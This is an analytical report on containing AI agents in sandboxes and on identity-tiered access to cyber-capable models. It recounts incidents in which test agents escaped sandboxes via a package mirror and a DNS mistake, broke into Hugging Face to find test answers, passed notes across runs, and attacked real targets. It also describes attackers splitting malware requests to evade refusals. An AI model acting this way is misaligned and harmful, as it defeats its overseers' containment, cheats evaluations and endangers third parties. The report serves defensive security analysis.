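OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection and got their packages from an internal mirror. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents in a test of hacking ability exploited a previously unknown flaw in that mirror and reached the internet through it. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

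OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took the mirror offline after finding that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI began containing the activity on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of these signs and failed to act on them. Logging worked reasonably well, since it produced alerts, but OpenAI had trouble deciding what they meant and who should stop the run.

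The incident also exposed problems with settings that look minor. Many sandboxes shared one login for the mirror, which OpenAI removed from new work in early July. Each run had its own container, but agents left notes in the mirror that agents in other runs found and answered. Erasing a sandbox therefore isn't enough if the services it can reach keep what the agent wrote to them.

Time limits also matter for containment. OpenAI found that the longer a model could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the exchange of notes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes. A cap on working time that barely slows a short debugging job may therefore protect the sandbox from an agent that has run out of legitimate options. It is unclear whether a cap would help as much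 against an agent whose user intends from the start for it to break out.

OpenAI designed its repairs on the assumption that any one part can fail. It now runs risky code in virtual machines, which separate the code more fully from the underlying computer. It also places one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. OpenAI bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, with the exception of a service that supplies cached pages. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that such work can still contact.

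Blocking a sandbox's internet access can be hard to get right. On 20 September, a model escaped an offline environment by exploiting a mistake in its DNS settings, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and had its own agents attack its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access, which OpenAI had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication. However, according to the same OpenAI statement, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. Training resumed on 1 October.

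According to the TechRadar piece, the July incident would have unfolded very differently in a properly configured sandbox. The piece rates OpenAI's network boundary 2 out of 4, based on public disclosures. The criticism of the design is fair, since a single permitted service stood between the agents and the internet. But proper configuration is hard to achieve if a company with OpenAI's resources still had a DNS mistake two months later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

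Tighter isolation also brought great cost and delays to research, as OpenAI described in an August post. After the incident, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Such a review would be much harder for a provider of customer sandboxes, which doesn't know what most of its customers' workloads are for.

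Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one cyber evaluation 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems but did not stop them from reaching systems outside AISI. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human reviewer rejected it.

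The instructions had named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. OpenAI notes in its account of the test that the instructions did not explain how agents could and could not use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. An egress restriction would have enforced the boundary regardless of how an agent interpreted its instructions.

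AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work after it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run, and redesigned the evaluations and their environments.

Misconfiguration caused other failures. SC Media describes a test of an OpenAI model that the security company Irregular ran in an environment that should have had no internet access but did. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. A DNS server that returned only test addresses would probably have prevented this. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three in which models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed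 to contact hadn't noticed.

### From test environments to customer products

All of these failures happened in evaluations whose conditions differed from those in customers' sandboxes, so the rates are no basis for estimating how often a customer's agent would do the same. OpenAI's agents ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that its products use. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than customers can buy, and most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. AISI's 10 runs in 122 came from a hacking test with an open network and the classifiers off.

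OpenAI's reassurance about its products doesn't fully apply to misuse either. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the test with the scaffold and standing instructions that Codex uses in production, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. But those models had attacked on their own while trying to finish a task, whereas a malicious customer would ask for the attack. Developers who build on a hosted model also write many of the agent's instructions themselves. OpenAI's finding that its production classifiers would have flagged the test's outputs as unsafe is more relevant, but it concerns detection and doesn't show whether the sandbox would hold.

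A customer product may have the same weaknesses, including a package mirror, shared logins, services that keep data between sessions, and a DNS setting that somebody can get wrong. A malicious customer has more reason to look for these than an agent stuck on an impossible task, and can return with new accounts. A provider should treat every service that sandboxed code can reach as part of the boundary and expect some of those services to fail.

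Government advice also separates testing from products. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with a model's safeguards reduced or switched off. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, a warning that fits what happened in AISI's test.

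Under the guidance, operators should also test their emergency shutdown procedures. This fills a gap in the scoring system TechRadar describes, which has no grade for what happens after containment fails. Providers of customer sandboxes could adopt all of this advice, but the document excludes production environments and refers readers instead to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia issued in May 2026 with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts more than 100 recommendations in it for organisations that design, deploy or operate agents. One of the main risks it lists is giving an agent more access than its task requires. A hosted sandbox with an open network creates this risk for every customer whose work could run offline.

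## Limiting tools for unverified users

Sandbox restrictions usually apply to every customer, so they limit honest developers as well as attackers. A provider can instead give customers more or less freedom depending on what it knows about them. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for cybersecurity work, where customers who prove who they are and what they do face fewer blocks.

### Withholding a tool, capping its use or blocking tasks

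If neither the developer with the booking website nor the attacker with the web server exploit has told the provider who they are, the provider has three options. It can withhold a tool, for example by letting unverified customers talk to the model but not use it to run code. It can cap the tool's use by limiting retries, run time or the number of agents working in parallel. Or it can leave the tool in place and block certain tasks, so that the agent tests the booking website but refuses to build the exploit.

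Results from He and colleagues suggest that withholding code execution would hinder the attacker most. But it would also keep the developer from running and testing code, which is much of the reason for using a coding agent. And it wouldn't stop customers from running the agent's code on their own machines.

Blocking specific tasks hinders developers much less than limiting tools does, since building a booking website, for example, rarely involves a forbidden task. But it works only if the provider recognises the task, and a series of small corrections may not reveal it.

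OpenAI and Anthropic mainly block tasks, then relax the blocks for verified customers. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared answers to the same requests at different access levels. One request was for a demonstration exploit for a published vulnerability. At the default level, either a safety system flagged the chat or GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help instead. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It still declined to run the exploit against a live site, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, would. The levels differed in which tasks were allowed, and OpenAI didn't have to remove anyone's command-line access. OpenAI picked these examples, so they illustrate the policy but don't measure how reliably it works.

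Anthropic's approach is similar. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), safeguards on its general models block most cyber work, but unverified customers can still use the models to review code or patch known flaws. Neither company's programme takes code execution away from customers who haven't joined.

Both companies do withhold whole models. OpenAI limits its specialised cyber models to approved customers, and Anthropic offers a restricted model's results without giving customers access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it. Its Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background to scan a customer's code, and the customer receives only a list of findings with suggested fixes.

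This comes closer to a loop-level control than anything else in the programmes, because the model can still work through many rounds but the customer can't choose what it does next. It suits a company that wants its own code checked, but it is little use to a penetration tester, who has to direct the work. The findings could still help an attacker if they listed flaws in an open-source program, so Anthropic still relies on customers to scan only code they own.

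### What a cap would have to count

The programmes contain few caps that would interrupt a loop. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* limits how many people in an organisation can use the higher tiers, but not how many rounds their agents can run. On two of Anthropic's subscription plans, customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on the Mythos and Fable models. They can then buy credits to continue, so this commercial limit would do little to stop a well-funded attacker.

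A provider using caps as a safeguard would have to decide what to count. A limit on parallel agents mostly slows the attacker down. Twenty independent half-hour attempts take 30 minutes with 20 agents and 10 hours with one, but the chance that at least one works is the same. A limit on retries works only if the attacker can't start again. If the provider counts retries per account, five accounts with four tries each allow as many fresh attempts as one account with twenty.

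Identity checks would help enforce caps, because pretending to be five people is harder than opening five accounts. But unverified customers haven't passed such a check, so the provider would have to count something weaker, such as payment cards or phone numbers. Caps are therefore easiest to enforce on verified customers, who presumably need them least.

Choosing a cap on the number of rounds is also hard. Legitimate jobs take anywhere from a few rounds to hundreds, so the count doesn't distinguish developers from attackers. The effect of a cap also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a test in which agents develop a browser vulnerability into a full exploit. With the standard limit of 300 turns, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, but the gap narrowed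 at 600 turns. A provider would therefore have to revise its cap with each new model, and a cap in the hundreds would leave most short debugging jobs untouched.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered good-faith security work, because the same request can serve either purpose. OpenAI would therefore use identity as extra evidence of a user's purpose. Individuals could verify themselves through an automated check, and researchers who needed still more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. Even verified users could not use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

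The April version added tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that OpenAI deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate, and that access should depend on objective, increasingly automated checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

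The difference was smaller for the most permissive model. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that access might come with limits where it couldn't see how customers used the model, for example because it had agreed not to keep their data or because they used the model through another company's platform.

In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said the preview was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. From June, it required individuals using its most capable and permissive models to sign in with phishing-resistant methods, so that a thief can't get in using anything captured by a fake login page. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems met this standard.

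The August version, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Daybreak Red adds exploit development and authorised attacks on live systems. OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced requests, including some for exploit chains and ways to bypass login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

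The gain from Blue was small because Blue removed the separate system that screens requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refused the most sensitive ones, as it had learned to do in training. For these tasks, nearly all the added risk therefore comes with Red. The test measured whether a model complied, not whether its exploits worked, and it didn't cover the everyday defensive requests that OpenAI designed Blue for.

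OpenAI has since changed both tiers. By November, its rules were as follows:

| Level | Who can have it | What it unlocks | What OpenAI asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Customers in general | General models with standard safeguards | No Daybreak check |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models | Individuals: a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Organisations: verification of the business |
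| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on more of the general models | Separate approval, stronger verification and single sign-on, which puts staff logins under the organisation's control |

In August, OpenAI had described Red as open to approved individuals too. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the two GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. An individual defender who passes the identity check therefore gets no reduction in refusals on several of the newest models. OpenAI is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

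The strictest requirements apply to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that an organisation with Red needs a further approval for this model. By default, the organisation must also give OpenAI a list of the network addresses from which its software will connect. A stolen access key then works only from those addresses. Daybreak is off until an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. This keeps powerful settings away from employees who don't need them, but it doesn't hinder an administrator who means harm.

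### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos, its most capable family of models for cyber work, and the original Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic merged them into a programme with three tiers. Anthropic sets out these conditions:

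| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Seats | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
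| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a testing team's record or credentials | Also authority to test such systems, and details of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Outbound network controls | Not on the list of requirements | Required | Required |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

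The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's own testing team must document the company's security programme, for example with a current certificate or a bug bounty scheme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its members' certifications, public work or a redacted report. An established testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers records it can check independently and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

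Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. Both upper tiers require background checks, devices the organisation controls and phishing-resistant sign-in. They also require outbound network controls, which the customer operates. But the organisation only has to attest that these controls are in place, so a dishonest one could attest falsely or switch them off later.

Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, the strings of characters that software uses to prove it may use an account. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and none from 15 December 2026. A seven-day key stolen at a random point in its life would still work for three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time for an agent, so banning keys is better than replacing them weekly. Anthropic's instructions for the two upper tiers appear to conflict. The application checklist includes replacing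 keys at least every seven days, while the setup steps include turning keys off.

All three tiers require data retention so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can join without data retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. These exceptions make sense for firms with secrets to protect, but they weaken one of the main benefits of verification, the provider's ability to trace misuse to a known customer.

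The programme also sets rules for products that customers build on Claude, where the attacker may be one of the customer's own clients. Approval normally extends only to an organisation's own code and systems. A security firm can apply separately to offer a service in which its staff operate the model and clients receive finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products and directs firms that want to build them to a separate partner programme.

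Anthropic kept adjusting the rules after the launch. In late October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave seven business days as the target for all reviews, and Anthropic wasn't reviewing any customer-facing products. By early December, it had set the separate targets, added Mythos 5.2 to the programme, and begun to accept products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Google Cloud customers can use Claude under these rules if they link their projects and agree to share data with Anthropic. Google sells access to Claude in this arrangement, which doesn't cover Google's own models.

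Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards gave these results:

| Access | Blocked | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
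| Defense | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, about the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. For attacks like these, Red Team Access is therefore effectively the same as having no safeguards, although Anthropic still blocks a few extreme actions, such as deploying ransomware. Safety in this tier depends mostly on the admission check and later monitoring.

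The result for unverified customers is reassuring but narrow, because the classifier recognised all 10 challenges from their first prompts, and real attackers have good reason to make their purpose less obvious. Fifty trials on 10 challenges also provide little evidence about rare failures. The four successes under Defense Access may matter more than one would expect from their number, because that tier is open to individuals and has no default limit on seats.

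### What an identity check can establish

Verification makes misuse harder because an attacker has to use their own identity, obtain someone else's, or set up a company with a plausible record. It also makes misuse easier to trace, and people who lose access need more than a new email address to return. This probably deters an opportunist who wants to try something once, but it is less likely to stop a criminal group that can buy documents or a state that can create companies and employ real testers.

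None of these checks proves intent, since a certified penetration tester can still attack a company that never hired them. The tester and the system's owner agree on permission to test between themselves, so the provider usually has only the tester's word for it. OpenAI forbids users from exceeding their authorization, but to enforce that rule it has to find out what they were authorized to do.

Someone other than the approved user may also gain access to an account. The two companies' requirements work best against theft. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device, so a thief who has only the password can't sign in. The owner can still hand over the key, sell access, or run requests for someone else. OpenAI bans sharing and resale, and Anthropic restricts seats in the upper tiers to members of the team named in the application.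 These rules give the companies grounds to withdraw access, but the companies first have to notice that someone else is using the account.

A limit on seats reduces this risk. Suppose that each account has a 0.1% chance per year of ending up with someone who would misuse it, independently of the others. An organisation with 25 seats then has a 2.5% chance of this happening to at least one account during the year. With 75 seats the chance is 7.2%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but it shows why a provider might leave seats unlimited in the tier where most attacks are still blocked and restrict them in the tiers where most are not.

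The checks can go wrong. In the autumn, OpenAI fixed a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and told their owners to apply again. OpenAI called this its own error but didn't explain what had happened. The fault may have let some people through without a proper check. Users who were entitled to access lost it with no guarantee of getting it back.

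### Reasons and objections

Providers run these programmes mainly because they can't yet tell good uses from bad ones by looking at the work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos generally. Anthropic has since released Fable 5, which blocks dual-use cyber work, and now lets verified defenders do some of that work. OpenAI has put more emphasis on speed, arguing in February that defenders should get strong tools first because many capable models, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available.

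Some researchers have found the process easy. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, published the account of a researcher whose work Claude blocked one morning and who had approval by the afternoon. The researcher welcomed the chance to work openly under their own name. This was under the earlier programme, which had only one level of access.

Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control*, a TechRadar opinion piece, that a vendor's approval doesn't make a business ready to use such models, and that businesses need their own guardrails. OpenAI partly concedes this in its advice to Daybreak customers, which tells them to isolate security work from sensitive systems, monitor what agents do and specify which targets are in scope. It also strongly encourages a mode in which an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before the agent takes them. These measures help honest businesses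 a lot, but a malicious customer can ignore them.

In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the analyst firm Forrester accepts that some uses are risky enough to justify identity checks, but warns that the checks may make services harder to use and push people elsewhere. If those who leave are mostly honest customers who value their privacy, the provider loses business without gaining much safety.

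The strongest complaint concerns independent researchers, who find and report many vulnerabilities. Anthropic admits them only to Defense Access, and OpenAI now normally admits them only to Blue. Under Defense Access, they can confirm that a flaw is real, but exploit development itself belongs to the next tier. A researcher might try to qualify by registering a company, though a one-person firm would still have to meet requirements written for teams. The restriction is easier to defend on security grounds than on fairness, because a provider can ask about an organisation's staff, devices and logs, whereas a lone researcher may have nothing comparable to show, however good their work is.

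Access also depends on an organisation's location and clients. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Concerns about diversion are reasonable, but these limits leave some hospitals and utilities with weaker tools because of where they are.

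Even a perfect identity check would apply only to people who request more access than the default allows. An attacker whose requests look like ordinary programming isn't blocked, so they never need to apply for more access or prove who they are.

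## When a person runs the code and pastes back the errors

A provider could withhold code execution from everyone who hasn't passed an identity check. An attacker who wants a web server exploit could still run the model's code on their own computer and paste the errors into a chat window. The model would explain what went wrong and write a correction, so the execution loop would continue.

### What the attacker loses and keeps

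A scaffold returns an error to the model as soon as a run ends. A person has to notice that the run has ended, find the error, copy it to the model, wait for the answer, put the new code in the right file and run it. One person can follow only a few programs at once, whereas an attacker with enough money can run a hundred agents in parallel and leave them working overnight.

The model also gets less information. An agent usually sees the full output of each run and can look for more on its own, for example by opening a log file or checking which version of a library the machine has. A person pastes whatever looks important, and a beginner may leave out the line that matters. A follow-up request can recover it, but that takes another round.

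The provider also loses the records from its own sandbox and sees only what the person pastes, although monitoring can still use that. Withholding execution therefore slows the attacker but lets the provider see less of the attacker's work.

The attacker still gets the AI's diagnosis and correction of each error, which are the parts of debugging that take skill. The shop owner could have repaired the sales script by pasting its error into a chat, without understanding it. People can rely on this kind of help for a long time. In an August threat report, Anthropic (2025) described North Korean workers who had gotten jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. They seemed unable to write or debug code without Claude, yet their work satisfied their employers.

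### How long a human relay takes

The hypothetical program with five faults, where each attempted fix works with probability 0.6, gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose the attacker has unlimited tries, and the program stops at the first fault it meets, so each round deals with one fault. A fault then takes 1/0.6, or about 1.7 rounds on average, and all five take about 8.3 rounds. If a round takes an agent one minute and a human relay ten, the times are as follows:

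| | Agent | Human relay |
|---|---|---|
| One program | About 8 minutes | About 83 minutes |
| Total work for 1,000 separate programs | About 139 machine-hours | About 1,390 hours of human work |
| Time until all 1,000 are finished | About 1.4 hours with 100 agents in parallel | About 35 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week |

For a single program, withholding execution delays the attacker by an hour and a quarter. Bad luck doesn't lengthen the delay much, since 12 rounds are enough about 94% of the time and take a person only two hours.

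The delay is a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs a thousand programs. The attacker could hire ten people and finish in about three and a half weeks, but would have to pay them and trust them not to talk. Withholding execution therefore limits large-scale misuse far more than it limits one determined attacker.

These times depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. If the person has to pay attention for only four of the ten minutes in each round, they could switch between conversations and finish the thousand programs in about 14 weeks. If each run reveals every remaining fault, one program takes about three rounds, or half an hour by hand. But if incomplete error messages lower the chance of a successful fix from 0.6 to 0.4, the average rises to 12.5 rounds, or a little over two hours.

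An attacker can send one working program to any number of people, or sell it to other criminals, so 83 minutes of work could still cause widespread harm. The delay matters more to attackers who have to repeat the loop, such as a group that rebuilds its malware whenever security software recognises it.

The delay from relaying commands by hand also matters for intrusions that take many steps. If each command took ten minutes to relay, 300 commands would take 50 hours. Many would take less time, but the defender would still have longer to notice the attack than if an agent were working alone.

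### Malware developers who debugged by chat

Attackers have used chat models this way. *Operation “ScopeCreep”*, from OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, describes a Russian-speaking developer who hid Windows malware in a fake copy of a popular video game tool. The developer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another.

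Several of the requests were ordinary debugging. In one, the developer supplied code whose web request kept failing and asked the model to fix it. In others, the developer asked for help with certificate errors and with a faulty function meant to send an alert when the malware infected a new victim. The code ran somewhere else, so the model could only work from what the developer told it.

Splitting the work among accounts presumably slowed the developer down, because a new conversation doesn't include the context from the last one. OpenAI still detected the activity, banned the accounts and worked with the company that hosted the code to take it down. OpenAI says the operation appeared to be at an early stage and that the developer's use of ChatGPT gave it the chance to intervene. Some samples had already appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, but OpenAI saw no sign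 that the program had spread widely.

OpenAI reported two similar cases that October. In *Cyber Operation: Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025), an operator using a few accounts kept returning to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the operator asked for components that had innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's models didn't run any of the tools, and the company couldn't verify what happened outside its platform.

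The other case, *Cyber Operation: Korean-language malware support* (2025), involved a group of accounts that each seemed to focus on one technical job. The work included debugging scripts that extract saved passwords from browsers. OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases and found no evidence that its models had given the attackers capabilities they couldn't have gotten from public sources.

At least two of these three operations involved people with technical knowledge. The ScopeCreep developer understood the internals of Windows, and many of the Russian-speaking operator's requests required similar expertise. For people like this, the model mostly saves time, and relaying errors by hand uses up some of the time saved.

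Someone who can't debug at all has more to gain from pasting errors back. Anthropic described a British ransomware seller who apparently couldn't build the complex parts of the program or fix problems without Claude. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 a package, so even one sale would pay well for 83 minutes of pasting. But it's unclear from Anthropic's account whether the seller used a chat window or an agent.

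The same report describes another developer whose malware samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. This developer used Claude's chat interface, its API and the Claude Code agent, so the two hours don't measure how quickly a person can run the code and paste back the errors.

These reports cover only people the companies caught. They don't give the number of debugging rounds or how long each took. They show that attackers debug malware by chat, but not how often it works.

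### When software returns the results

The tenfold delay applies only if a person relays the results. With a command-line agent, the customer's own scaffold returns each result to the model, so closing the provider's sandbox hardly slows the loop. To preserve the delay, the provider would have to prevent customers' software from driving the model. It would have to withhold both programming interfaces and command-line agents from unverified customers, since a developer can connect a scaffold to either. The developer with the booking website would lose the agent too. The provider could instead restrict only accounts it already suspects, which would spare most honest customers but require it to detect the misuse first.

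Attackers already use client-side tools heavily. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. In one major espionage campaign, the attackers ran Claude Code on their own machine alongside standard hacking tools.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied records that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The records included prompt histories from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which the hackers had used to write malware and look for vulnerabilities. Hackers careless enough to expose their records may not be typical, but some attackers already have tools that make pasting back errors unnecessary.

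Guru and colleagues also compared accounts by how they reached the model. Those that used only chat, only the programming interface or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is some evidence that a chat-only attacker can be dangerous, but it can't establish that taking away execution makes no difference. The risk score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, and doesn't measure how many working programs an attacker produced or how quickly. Anthropic also selected the accounts because it had enough detail about them, so they aren't a random sample of misuse.

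Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, which a person can do at home with as many pauses as necessary. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to another inside a victim's network. A human relay is a much greater handicap in that work because the defender may react between steps. But those 54 accounts had the highest average risk score, so a control that hinders them may be worth more than one would expect from the group's size.

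Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, distinguishes an operation's autonomy from the harm it does. Some attackers used Claude conversationally, as an engineering assistant for building malware and phishing kits. In most of the operations described, the model carried out or coordinated the work itself, but a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. According to Anthropic, autonomy makes operations faster, larger in scale and cheaper.

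This agrees with the calculation for the five-fault program, but a person who directs every step isn't necessarily a human relay, because an agent may still run the commands and read the results. The serious compromises therefore show that attackers can do great harm without a fully autonomous agent, but not that they could have done it by copying and pasting.

### Beginners with a chat model and with an agent

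A good test of what beginners lose would give them all the same model and have half use it in a chat window and half as an agent. Two studies by RAND, a research institute, come close to this comparison.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with access to AI models. Most differences in how many people completed a whole attack were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

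The models seemed to help novices most at the beginning, by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-up requests.

RAND then tried the same challenges with an agent, Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge, taking less than an hour on each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, participants had up to eight hours, and even technical people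 with chatbots failed to solve the harder challenges.

The model and the interface changed together, so the execution loop may not explain the whole improvement. The participants had used 2025 models, which were weaker than those in the later test. The researchers also ran the agent themselves instead of giving it to a new group of beginners.

The eight-hour trial was also long enough that slow pasting alone is unlikely to explain why almost everyone failed. At ten minutes a round, participants had time for 48 rounds, nearly six times the average that the five-fault program needs, though the challenges were probably harder than that program. The participants may not have known what to ask or which output to report, and the models may not have been good enough to help them. A newer model in a chat window might therefore get beginners much further than the 2025 models did, even if it couldn't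 run code.

Agents don't always help beginners, either. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, describes a three-day capture-the-flag competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. The company compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. Teams chose whether to use agents, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The contrast with RAND's result could also mean that beginners do best when they leave a capable agent alone.

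*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports the idea that a person in the middle can waste some of a model's ability. On biology problems solved on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, because the novices weren't getting the best available answers out of them. If the same is true of debugging, withholding execution would add minutes to each round and also reduce the help beginners get from the model.

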